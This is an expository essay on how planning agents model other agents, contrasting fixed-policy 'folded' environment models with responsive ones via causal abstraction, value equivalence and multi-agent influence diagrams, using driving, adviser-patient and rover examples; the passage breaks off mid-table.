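# Other agents in a world model: fixed environment or decision-makers who respond

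## What does it mean to treat another agent as part of the environment?

An agent that plans, here called the planner, needs a model of the world from which it can predict the results of each action it might take. That world usually contains other agents. A shopkeeper has customers and competitors, a self-driving car shares the road with human drivers, and a doctor's advice helps only if the patient follows it. The planner can represent these others as decision-makers with beliefs and aims of their own. Or, with much less effort, it can observe how they usually behave and include that behaviour in the model as another regularity of the world, like the weather or the grip of a road surface.

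The simpler method, treating other agents as part of the environment, is very common. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, list it among the unstated assumptions of machine learning. They write that other agents, where designers model them at all, end up "absorbed into the environment as objects to predict". They think this is a serious mistake for any system that will act among people and institutions able to push back. Yet many engineers make the same assumption on purpose and get good results. Explaining how both can be right requires specifying exactly what the model holds constant, which takes a few ideas from the theory of causation.

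### Causal models, interventions and policies

A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which influence which, and a mechanism for each variable that specifies how its value depends on the variables pointing into it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a garden sprinkler in an introductory post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. One variable is whether the sprinkler is on, another is whether the grass turns green, and an arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. The sprinkler's mechanism is the probability that it is on. The grass's mechanism is the probability that it turns green when the sprinkler is on and the probability that it turns green when the sprinkler is off. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the probability of every combination of outcomes.

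An intervention changes one or more of these mechanisms from outside. If someone opens the tap, the sprinkler's mechanism changes from "on with such-and-such a probability" to "on", and the effect on the grass can be recalculated with the new mechanism. This effect cannot be predicted from statistics alone, because the same table of frequencies fits a garden where the sprinkler greens the grass and one where green grass sets off the sprinkler, and opening the tap makes the grass greener only in the first. A "soft" intervention replaces one table of probabilities with another instead of forcing a value, for instance by changing how often a timer turns the sprinkler on.

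Mr Jones looks out of the window at his garden and turns the sprinkler on if it isn't raining. His rule for choosing an action based on what he observes is a policy. (Strictly, the rule for a single decision is a decision rule, and a policy is the set of rules for all of an agent's decisions, but the difference rarely matters below.) Like any other mechanism, the policy can be written as a table that gives the probability of each output for each input. But Mr Jones chooses his policy to get a green lawn, whereas the mechanism for the grass comes from nature. He might choose a different policy if the lawn worked differently.

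*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as effectively as a well-chosen plug, but it would not change if the pipe got wider.

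In the worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3, so a mouse that knows the set-up goes right. If someone changes the set-up so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it starts going left and again finds the cheese with probability 0.7. A clockwork mouse built to go right would be indistinguishable to an observer before the change, but afterwards it would keep going right and find the cheese with probability 0.3.

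Surprisingly, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because if the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would go on switching it exactly as before. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. The same distinction applies to much of machine learning. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy learned by trial and error and then frozen is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Whether something responds therefore depends partly on how long one watches it and how much of its history one includes.

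A coarse model replaces many detailed variables with a few summary ones. A detailed model of a patient might include symptoms, memories of past treatment, trust in the doctor and a half-remembered newspaper article, whereas a coarse one might include only the share of recommendations that patients accept. All useful models are coarse to some degree. Causal abstraction is a formal notion of when a coarse model still agrees with a detailed one about the effects of a stated set of interventions. Replacing a person with a rate of behaviour is a rather drastic way to coarsen a model.

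### Fixed actions, fixed rules and rules that change

"Holding the other agents fixed" can mean two different things, and driving simulators show both. Engineers record real traffic, then test a new driving program in the recorded scene. The program will not drive exactly as the original driver did, so the engineers must decide what the surrounding cars should do when its driving differs.

The simplest way to treat other agents as part of the environment is to hold their *actions* fixed by replaying a recording. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving program among road users that follow their recorded paths regardless of what the program does. If the program brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and may run straight through the program's car. *DriveMLP* replays the recording because its training signal compares the program's position with that of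 the recorded expert. If the surrounding cars reacted to the program, the traffic would no longer match the traffic the expert drove in.

Alternatively, the simulator can make the surrounding cars follow a rule. The nuPlan benchmark, introduced in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), offers both replayed cars and "reactive" ones that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. If the car in front brakes, a reactive car brakes too. Pedestrians and cyclists in the same simulation still follow the recording, so a single scene can contain some agents with fixed actions and others with fixed rules. Reacting well is difficult, and *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) aims to measure it by giving simulators driving behaviour that departs from the recording and checking how the surrounding vehicles handle it.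 The paper argues that existing tests mostly reward resemblance to the recording.

Game theorists have long made the same distinction. *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) defines an "open-loop" equilibrium as one in which each player commits to a set of actions that does not adjust if the state of play changes. In a "feedback" equilibrium, each player measures the state at every step and uses a rule to choose an action.

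A car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model responds to what the planner does at every moment, but its rule for responding never changes. Real drivers can change the rule itself in response to the planner's *policy*, of which any single manoeuvre is only a sample. If people heard that a certain make of self-driving car always gives way, some would start cutting in front of it, including people who would never have tried it with a human driver. Even a very realistic driver formula can't capture this change if it stays the same for every driving program under test.

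Whether another agent changes its policy in response to an intervention depends on whether it knows about the intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job market. A worker, either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system has access to the worker's degree status but not their temperament. If someone forces the worker to attend and the firm doesn't know, the hiring rule stays the same. Suppose instead that a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random, and the firm knows this. A degree now carries no information about temperament, and with half the workers hard-working and the payoffs in the example, the firm does best to change its rule and offer everyone a job.

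Hammond and colleagues call the secret change a post-policy intervention, because it comes after the agents have settled on their policies and they cannot adapt to it. The lottery is a pre-policy intervention, one the agents know of before they choose. The labels suggest a timetable, but the difference lies in what people know when they choose their rules, and the order of moves within the game may be identical in both cases. (Their paper builds a whole formalism, causal games, to keep the two apart.)

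### The folding formula

The step that turns another agent into a piece of environment is a short calculation. Write *s* for the present state of the world, *a* for the planner's action, *b* for the other agent's action and *s′* for the state that comes next. The world itself supplies *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*), the probability of each next state given what both of them do. The other agent supplies a policy, π_other(*b* | *s*, *a*), the probability of each of its actions given the state and what the planner has just done. Averaging over the other agent's actions gives

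$$P_{\text{fixed}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{other}}(b \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

Suppose a car signals to merge. The driver alongside makes room with probability 0.8; the merge then succeeds 95% of the time, and otherwise only 10% of the time. The folded model contains one number, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. A patch of ice could have produced the same 0.78. (Where both agents move at once and cannot see each other's move, the policy depends on *s* alone, and the rest of the formula stands.)

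A model built this way is a fixed-policy model. The left-hand side no longer contains *b*, so the problem has the form of a single-agent problem. This is the main appeal, because the mathematics and software for single-agent problems are far more developed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) states that single-agent methods suffice if the other agents are not learning.

Research on AI assistants routinely treats the human as part of the environment. *AvE* (2020) trains an assistant to help a person whose goal and policy it does not know, so the method includes the person's actions in the environment's transition function, alongside the physics. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to help someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. They set the task up as a game between two players who share a goal, but to solve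 it they start with a fixed model of the human, trained to imitate human play. Earlier work by Shah and colleagues showed that finding the assistant's best response to such a model is a single-agent problem with some facts hidden from the assistant.

With the assistant's help, the simulated human needed about 158 building actions instead of 200, and the assistant built roughly 27% of the house. Real people in a follow-up study also needed significantly fewer actions. Although the simulated human was folded into the environment, its choices still depended on the state of the building and therefore on what the assistant had just done. In one of the published episodes with human players, the assistant builds the walls too high, the human knocks out a block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. Folding the human into the environment allows for these reactions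 but leaves out any change in *how* the human responds, such as becoming wary of the assistant, which people who share its goal have little reason to do.

The gap shows up in the notation. The other agent's policy in the formula depends on the planner's action *a*, and nothing in it depends on the planner's policy, which one can write as π. A responsive model puts that dependence in:

$$P_{\pi}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{other}}^{\pi}(b \mid s, a)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

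The superscript means that the other agent's rule may depend on the planner's policy, π. Trivedi and colleagues likewise write *P* with a subscript π because, once a system is in use and others have adapted to it, the probabilities it faces depend on the policy it runs, even though the laws of physics have stayed the same. A planner comparing two policies therefore has to work out transition probabilities for each one, rather than testing both against the same set.

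Researchers who train several learning programs together encounter the same problem in practice and call it non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the term "perspective environment" for the world as one agent encounters it, with all the other agents included as part of that world. An agent's expected reward in this environment can fall even when its own policy and the objective world haven't changed, because another agent has updated its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to improving a policy on past data. This is sound when the future resembles the past, but other agents change the future as they learn.

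Learning follows rules too, so in principle a planner can also fold another agent's learning rule into the environment. A patient who stops taking advice after being let down twice may have followed one unchanging rule, "trust until betrayed twice", provided that the rule's input includes the patient's memory. *SOM* (2026), a method for language-model agents that play against opponents, defines a policy in this wide sense, as a map from the whole history of observations to probabilities of actions. Whether an agent is reacting under a fixed rule or changing its rule therefore depends on what counts as an observation. It matters more to the planner whether the rule's inputs include the planner's own policy or information about it, and in most folded models they do not.

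Modeling how other agents respond to the planner also creates difficulties. Their response may depend on what they expect the planner to do, which depends on what the planner expects them to do. Meulemans and colleagues make this regress of mutual prediction the central problem of their paper. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that treating other agents as fixed is the standard way to keep such problems solvable.

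### An adviser and a patient

An invented example with numbers shows how the possibilities differ. An adviser sees patients one at a time and may recommend a treatment that suits 30% of them. Only the adviser can tell which patients it suits, but the patients know the 30% figure. A patient gains 10 from the treatment if it is suitable, loses 10 if it is not, and gets 0 without it. The adviser earns 1 each time a patient accepts the treatment.

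So far the adviser has recommended the treatment only to patients it suits, and patients have accepted exactly when advised to. Uptake, the share of patients who take the treatment, is therefore 0.3. Patients gain 3 on average, and the adviser earns 0.3 per patient.

The adviser now considers recommending the treatment to everybody and builds a model from past cases, in which patients took the treatment whenever the adviser recommended it and never otherwise. If the model treats the patient as part of the environment, a recommendation always leads to treatment, with probability 1. This fixed-policy model predicts that everybody will take the treatment and that the adviser's earnings will more than triple.

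A recommendation proved that the treatment was suitable under the old policy, but a patient who learns of the new policy can no longer treat it as evidence. The chance of suitability stays at 0.3 whatever the adviser recommends, so accepting is now worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average, and declining is worth 0. Every patient who has heard of the new policy declines, uptake falls to 0, and the adviser earns less than before the change.

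| What stays constant about the patient | Uptake if the adviser always recommends | Patient's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: those who accepted before accept again, the rest do not | 0.3 | 3 |
| Rule: accept when advised, otherwise go without | 1.0 | −4 |
| Neither: the patient learns of the new policy and chooses a new rule | 0 | 0 |

The adviser's new policy looks pointless if we replay the recorded acceptances, as a log-replay simulator would, profitable if we assume the patient keeps following the same rule, and ruinous if we let the patient respond. All three assumptions fit the past record perfectly. We can't tell from that record whether the patient accepts whatever the adviser recommends or accepts because the recommendations have so far been worth following, since it contains no case in which the adviser recommended an unsuitable treatment.

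The prediction of 1.0 is correct if the adviser switches policy in secret, because uptake then rises to 1.0 and stays there until patients start comparing notes. The fixed-policy model therefore correctly predicts the effect of a post-policy intervention. But an adviser choosing a lasting policy in a town where people talk needs to know the effect of a pre-policy intervention, which this model does not predict.

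This raises two questions. The first is which consequences of the planner's choices such a model gets wrong, under what conditions, and by how much. The second, which would remain even if every prediction were correct, is what, if anything, such a model can express about whether the other agents chose what they did. In the secret version of the story, the model correctly predicts that all the patients will take the treatment, which loses them 4 each on average. It represents them as moving from "advised" to "treated" with probability 1, exactly as it represented the patients whom the adviser had advised honestly.

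## When is a model that holds other agents' policies fixed exactly right?

A fixed-policy model gave the adviser the right answer about a secret change of policy but the wrong answer about a public one. Such models are exact for a large class of problems, and the proofs apply to people as well as to ice on the road.

### A rover and a satellite

*Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) describes a rover that crosses a planet towards a target site. The rover gets a reward for arriving and a penalty each time it fails to step forward. A satellite sometimes sends it a route plan, which makes a successful step more likely. Whether the satellite sends a plan may depend on its battery, the needs of other rovers and many other things the rover can't see.

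A full model of the rover's situation would include all of that. But the satellite affects the rover in only one way, so the rover needs just the probability that a plan will be available at the next step. Past plans carry some information about the state of the battery, so this probability depends on the history of which steps came with a plan and which did not. Calling that history *d*, the folding formula becomes

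$$P(s' \mid s, d, a) = \sum_b I(b \mid d)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where *I*(*b* | *d*), the "influence", is the probability of each satellite action given the history. Once the satellite's policy is fixed, the best policy in this small model is also the best response to the satellite in the full one. The rover loses nothing by leaving out the battery and the other rovers.

Even against fixed policies, a planner without this shortcut has to reason about the whole state of the world and the private histories of all the other agents, which *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes as computationally intractable. The shortcut can also require heavy computation, because the number of possible histories usually grows exponentially with time, so Congeduti and colleagues train neural networks to approximate the influence. The resulting errors come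 from the learning, not from treating the satellite as part of the environment.

### Intervene then summarise, or summarise then intervene

The rover's result concerns reward. Causal abstraction is a more general notion, which covers whatever a coarse model predicts. It starts with a map τ (tau) that turns each detailed state into a coarse one. If the detailed state records which of a hundred patients accepted a treatment, τ might simply count them. Next comes a list of allowed interventions on the detailed model, and a second map, ω (omega), that translates each of them into an intervention on the coarse model. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if

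$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{\,i}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

The left side gives the probabilities obtained by intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result. The right side gives those obtained by translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model. The two sides must be equal. Every coarse intervention must also be the translation of some detailed one, and the translation must respect order, meaning that if one detailed intervention adds something to another, its translation must add something to the other's translation. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls any mismatch between the two sides "abstraction error".

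Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a model without causal loops, a modeller can drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets directly, and the model of the remaining variables stays exact. This is why folding works. In the merging example, the other driver's action lies between the planner's signal and the outcome of the merge. If nobody intervenes on that action directly, for instance by grabbing the other driver's wheel, the planner can average over it and keep only the 0.78.

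Coarse variables can also fail, and the standard example is total cholesterol in the blood. Researchers once thought it was a cause of heart disease, and tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the variable itself, which is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

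Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with deliberately simple numbers. LDL and HDL vary independently around an average of 0, with equal spread, and a person's heart disease score is on average 2 × LDL − HDL. In a population nobody has interfered with, people whose total (LDL + HDL) is *t* have an average score of *t*/2. A coarse model fitted to these people therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5. But a diet that raises the total by 1 increases the score by 2 if it does so through LDL, and lowers the score by 1 if it does so through HDL.

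The coarse model is still right about some diets. A diet that raises both LDL and HDL by 0.5 raises the score by exactly 0.5, as predicted. The model of total cholesterol is exact if the only interventions allowed are those that raise LDL and HDL equally, because these diets preserve the mix on which the figure of 0.5 depends. More generally, Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a model can be valid for a small set of actions and fail for a larger one.

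### Choosing the allowed interventions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, also restrict the allowed interventions to make an abstraction work. In their physics example, the detailed model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Mass alone doesn't determine either energy, so their rule for translating interventions turns a change in mass alone into "do nothing" in the coarse model. But if an object of 1 kg is moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, doubling its mass doubles its kinetic energy from 0.5 joules and its potential energy from 9.81 joules. The abstraction works if the modeller allows only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

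In another of their examples, a campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. If the campaign can intervene only by choosing what to air, a coarse model with three group totals and a winner is exact. That model could not represent an intervention on one person's vote. It is exact even though the voters respond to the campaign, because the way they respond never changes.

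Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give several sensible reasons for restricting the interventions. Some interventions have no clean translation, some aren't feasible and some don't interest the modeller. But the restriction can make exactness far too easy to achieve. Beckers and Halpern point out that if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each model has a single certain outcome, then two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other.

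Jørgensen and colleagues describe a related trick in an invented dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and tells Omar to test this by intervening on B. Whenever his results contradict her model, she says he must have done something other than the intervention she meant. When his results agree with it, she says the model is confirmed. Under that reading of "intervention", every model that fits the original observations passes every test.

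After the patients refuse treatment, the adviser could defend the fixed-policy model in the same way, by arguing that the announcement changed the patients' beliefs as well as the adviser's policy, so the model was never meant to cover it. This is a fair description of what happened, but it defends the model only if the adviser ruled out announcements beforehand. In that case, the model can't help anybody choose a policy that will become public.

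In the language of causal abstraction, the adviser has the cholesterol problem. Two different detailed interventions have the same translation.

| Detailed intervention | Coarse translation | Coarse prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet raises LDL and HDL by 0.5 each | Raise total by 1 | Score rises by 0.5 | Score rises by 0.5 |
| Diet raises LDL by 1 | Raise total by 1 | Score rises by 0.5 | Score rises by 2 |
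| Adviser switches policy in secret | Always recommend | Uptake 1.0 | Uptake 1.0 |
| Adviser switches policy in public | Always recommend | Uptake 1.0 | Uptake 0 |

A fixed-policy model is thus an exact abstraction for the planner's individual actions and for post-policy interventions, which occur after the other agents have chosen their policies. It is no longer exact if it must also cover pre-policy interventions that lead those agents to choose different policies. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) states the general principle that a causal abstraction is only as strong as the set of questions about interventions for which it holds.

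### Value equivalence and the "true environment"

A planner might try to avoid this by building a model that is right for every policy it could adopt. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn reward, have defined this idea precisely.

Such programs often judge a policy π by repeating a calculation known as a Bellman update. It starts with any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, and produces a new one:

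$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big].$$

The new number for a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected old number for the next state under the policy, with the old number multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The update depends on the environment through the reward *r* and the probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of each next state. Repeating the update many times gives the policy's long-run value from each state.

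Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a model needs to be right only about these updates. Given a chosen set of policies and a set of functions, two models are value equivalent if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A small model can then be as good as a perfect one for the planner. Grimm and colleagues argue that this helps explain the success of programs such as DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a learned model that need not reproduce everything the program observes.

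Adding policies or functions to the sets leaves fewer models that qualify. In the limit, only the true environment remains, or no model at all if the true environment was not among the candidates. With a finite number of states and actions, as many policies as there are actions are enough to reach this limit, provided that between them they choose every action in every state. For an adviser who can either recommend or stay silent, two policies are enough, "always recommend" and "never recommend", together with a rich enough set of functions.

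A value-equivalent model has to be right about "always recommend", the policy that ruined the adviser. This requirement doesn't prevent the failure because *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), like the folding formula, does not depend on the planner's policy. The "true environment" consists of the medicine and the patients' original rule. Testing a model against every policy the adviser could adopt therefore means testing each policy on patients who never learn of it.

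*Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) makes the hidden assumption explicit by adding a parameter, κ (kappa), for the other agent's behaviour. Each value of κ defines a separate environment with the same physical dynamics and reward function. Value equivalence can identify one of these environments perfectly without indicating which one the planner will face after a change of policy. If the others keep learning, κ keeps changing. This is non-stationarity, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) also calls the moving target problem.

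A later refinement has the same limit. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the right long-run value for each policy in a chosen set. Even when the set contains every policy, several different models may qualify, because a model can be completely wrong about irrelevant details such as the background of an image. Any of these models still yields an optimal policy, but only for an environment whose probabilities stay the same whichever policy the planner adopts. In the adviser example, that environment is a town whose patients will follow their old rule forever.

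### Two worlds with the same record

The planner may have difficulty learning from experience whether the others will respond, as a small example from Beckers and Halpern suggests. In one model, the second of two switches copies the first. In another, the switches are independent, but the only allowed interventions set both to the same position. The switches behave alike under the interventions allowed in each model, even though only the first model has a causal link between them.

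The same can happen with patients. Suppose two worlds differ only in why patients accept treatment. In one, the patient weighs the advice in light of how the adviser is known to decide, while in the other, the patient complies by habit. Under the adviser's original policy, patients in both worlds accept treatment exactly when advised to.

Now let the adviser try anything at all, for as long as it likes, on the one condition that the patients' rules stay put. It can secretly recommend the treatment to people it doesn't suit, or toss a coin for each patient. The probability of any complete history of events is a product over time steps:

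$$P(\text{history}) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid \text{past})\; \pi_{\text{other}}(b_t \mid s_t, a_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t).$$

The starting state has the same probabilities in both worlds. Inside the product, the adviser controls the first factor. The second is the patients' rule, which is also the same in both worlds, and medical facts determine the last. Every history therefore has the same probability in both worlds, so no amount of data can shift the adviser's odds between them.

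Then the adviser announces that it will recommend the treatment to everybody. Uptake falls to 0 in the first world and rises to 1.0 in the second. Any method that predicts uptake from the record alone must give the same number in both worlds, and whatever number it gives will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. More computing power or a better learning algorithm would not help. (Economists have a name for the general problem. Sargent (1975), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, applied it to two rival theories of the economy.)

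An obvious reply is that the adviser should test the change in public on a small scale. This can work, but a cautious test may reveal nothing. Suppose the adviser openly begins to recommend the treatment to a share *q* of the patients it doesn't suit, as well as to all those it does. The chance that a recommended treatment is suitable becomes

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}.$$

With gains and losses of equal size, accepting is worthwhile if the treatment is more likely than not to suit someone advised to take it, which holds while *q* is below 3/7, or about 43%. At *q* = 0.2, the treatment suits 68% of the people advised to take it, so patients who weigh the advice still accept, and uptake is 0.44 in both worlds. As *q* increases, uptake climbs in both worlds until the adviser is recommending the treatment to 60% of all patients. Just beyond that point, uptake drops to 0 in the first world, where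 patients weigh the advice, and keeps climbing in the second. An adviser who extrapolated from a series of successful small tests could raise *q* past that point and lose all uptake in the first world.

Other kinds of evidence could distinguish between the worlds sooner. The adviser could ask patients why they accept, or find out what happened in another town when a trusted doctor became less reliable. It could also work out what a sensible person would do, given what patients stand to gain and lose. All of this is information about the patients' reasons, which a fixed-policy model has no variable for.

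### When fixing is safe

A planner that uses a fixed-policy model therefore needs a reason from outside the record to expect that the other agents' policies won't change. There are several such reasons, and any one is enough.

Other agents may not find out that a policy has changed, in which case they won't respond to the change. A driver who merges once in an unusual way reveals very little about their policy, and other drivers won't change their habits because of it. A policy is harder to keep secret when a system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, because the people affected can compare their experiences.

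The others may also know about the change but have no stake in it. If the rover starts taking a different route, a satellite that sends plans based only on the state of its battery has no reason to change its rule, but one that chooses which rover to help may have a reason. More precisely, the others have no reason to change if their old rule is still the best one available to them, as it was for the patients while *q* was below 3/7. A diagram of who influences and observes what is often enough to show that one agent's policy can't matter to another's choice. Trivedi and colleagues add that the stake tends to grow with the planner's ability. A weak system that exploits a regularity in other people's behaviour may provoke only small adaptations, while a more capable one exploits it more deeply and gives them a stronger incentive to change.

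Sometimes other agents want to respond but can't do so in time. Trivedi and colleagues observe that AI developers can update a system within days, whereas people and institutions take weeks, months or years to learn new skills, revise routines and pass legislation. A fixed-policy model might accurately predict the first week after a change but be badly wrong about the first year. Whether the model is safe to use then depends on how far ahead the planner is looking and whether the planner can reverse the change later. Slow response is also a poor assumption when the other agents are software, since pricing algorithms, for example, can learn in response to one another.

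Finally, the others' rules may be fixed. The clearest case is a trained policy that no longer learns, such as the program in a factory robot between updates. A model can safely treat such a rule as part of the environment, but it needs to include everything the rule takes as input. For example, a language model whose training has ended may behave differently if someone tells it that the adviser now recommends the treatment to everybody. The planner's model then fails if it has no variable for what the language model has been told, even though the language model's rule hasn't changed.

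## How do causal games represent agents who can respond?

A causal game represents each agent's policy as a variable with causes as well as effects, whereas a fixed-policy model represents the other agents' policies only as numbers in a table. Causal games build on an older way of drawing games as graphs.

### Drawing a game as a graph

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, explain the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) with a story about two neighbours. Alice would like a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks it, and she considers poisoning the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Before winter, Alice has to decide about the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but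 not how healthy the tree is.

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) contains three kinds of variables. Chance variables, such as whether the tree gets sick, have tables of probabilities, as in any causal model. Decision variables, such as whether Bob calls the doctor, each belong to one agent. Utility variables record the agents' payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it. Bob knows whether the tree is sick but not whether it was poisoned, so his decision has an arrow from the sickness and none from the poisoning.

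Decisions start out without tables, and the agents' decision rules supply them. Write π for the full set of decision rules and pa for the values of a variable's "parents", the variables with arrows into it. The probability of any complete outcome *v* is then

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(v) = \prod_{\text{chance, utility } V} \Pr(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\;\prod_{\text{decisions } D} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D).$$

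The terms in the two products have the same form, so, as Koller and Milch point out, filling in a decision rule turns the decision into a chance variable and leaves a smaller game among the remaining decisions. If we fill in Bob's rule, Alice faces a single-agent problem in which Bob's decision is a chance variable, like the winter. This is the folding step from the merging example, drawn as a graph.

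Koller and Milch wanted to solve games faster. In one of their examples, landowners along a new road each choose among three kinds of building. With only four landowners, the standard tabular form of the game would have about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Their algorithm solved the game for 34 landowners in under an hour and a half by splitting it into parts and solving them in sequence. Splitting the game requires testing which decision rules an agent has to know before choosing its own, and this test also helps to show who might respond to whom.

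### When does one agent need to know another's rule?

To judge whether poisoning the tree is worthwhile, Alice needs to know how likely Bob is to call the doctor when it looks sick. Bob can choose his rule without knowing hers because he sees whether the tree is sick, and once he knows that, knowing whether Alice poisoned it wouldn't change his estimate of its chances of survival. Bob's rule is therefore "strategically relevant" to Alice's decision, but hers is not relevant to his. In general, the rule for a decision *D′* is strategically relevant to a decision *D* if changing only the rule for *D′* can make an optimal rule for *D* stop being optimal.

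An agent who sees what another agent did may still need to know the rule behind the action. Koller and Milch show this with a small card game. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The other sees the bet but not the card, and then decides whether to bet too. A bet from someone who bets only on high cards means something different from a bet by someone who bets on everything, so the second player needs to know the first player's rule. Patients have the same problem when they hear a recommendation but can't see whether the treatment suits them.

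The test for strategic relevance uses only the graph. Add an extra variable Π<sub>*D′*</sub> with an arrow into *D′* to stand for the rule at *D′*. The rule is relevant to *D*, which belongs to agent *i*, if

$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp\; U^i \cap \mathrm{Desc}_D \;\mid\; D, \mathrm{Pa}_D.$$

*U<sup>i</sup>* ∩ Desc<sub>*D*</sub> is the set of agent *i*'s payoffs downstream of *D*, and Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is what the agent observes before deciding. The crossed-out symbol means "not separated from". The formula holds if learning the other agent's rule could still change what agent *i* expects to gain from an action, once *i* has taken into account everything it observes.

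Two variables are separated if every path between them is closed. Information passes along a chain, A → B → C, or a fork, A ← B → C, unless B is known. When both arrows point into B, as in A → B ← C, the path is closed unless B or something downstream of it is known. For example, rain and a neighbour's sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the grass is wet, learning that it hasn't rained makes the sprinkler a more likely explanation.

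In the tree story, the path from Alice's rule to Bob's payoff runs through the poisoning, the sickness and the death of the tree. This is a chain, and Bob sees the sickness, so the path is closed. In the adviser example, the path is

$$\Pi_{\text{adviser}} \rightarrow \text{recommendation} \leftarrow \text{suitability} \rightarrow \text{patient's payoff}.$$

The path is open because its arrows collide at the recommendation, which the patient hears. The patient's best rule can therefore depend on the adviser's policy.

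Koller and Milch prove that if the test finds no open path, the other agent's rule is irrelevant for all probabilities and payoffs. If there is an open path, the rule is relevant for some probabilities and payoffs, but not necessarily for all. For example, the path to the patient's payoff is always open, but a small enough change in the adviser's policy doesn't change the patient's best rule.

### Giving every mechanism its own variable

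Hammond and colleagues build on MAIDs in two ways. First, they change what the arrows mean. In a MAID, the arrows between chance variables need not be causal. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows correctly predict the effects of interventions, whichever decision rules the agents choose.

The difference matters for signals. In Hammond and colleagues' introductory post, Mr Jones sometimes sows new grass and is more likely to run the sprinkler when he has. Birds want to eat the seeds but can see only the sprinkler. Seeds are more likely to be there when it is running, but turning it on does not put seeds in the ground. The birds care about the watering only as a sign of seeds, because the only directed path from the sprinkler to their food goes through their own decision about where to look.

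The second change is to give each variable an extra parent, its mechanism variable, which stands for the table or rule that governs it. Hammond and colleagues write Θ for the mechanisms of chance and utility variables and Π for decision rules. They then draw arrows into each decision rule from the mechanisms that matter to the agent choosing it, and call the result a mechanised graph. For the job market example, the mechanism variables and the arrows between them are:

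| Mechanism variable | What it stands for | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|
| Θ<sub>T</sub> | Share of workers who are hard-working | None |
| Θ<sub>W</sub> | Worker's payoffs | None |
| Θ<sub>F</sub> | Firm's payoffs | None |
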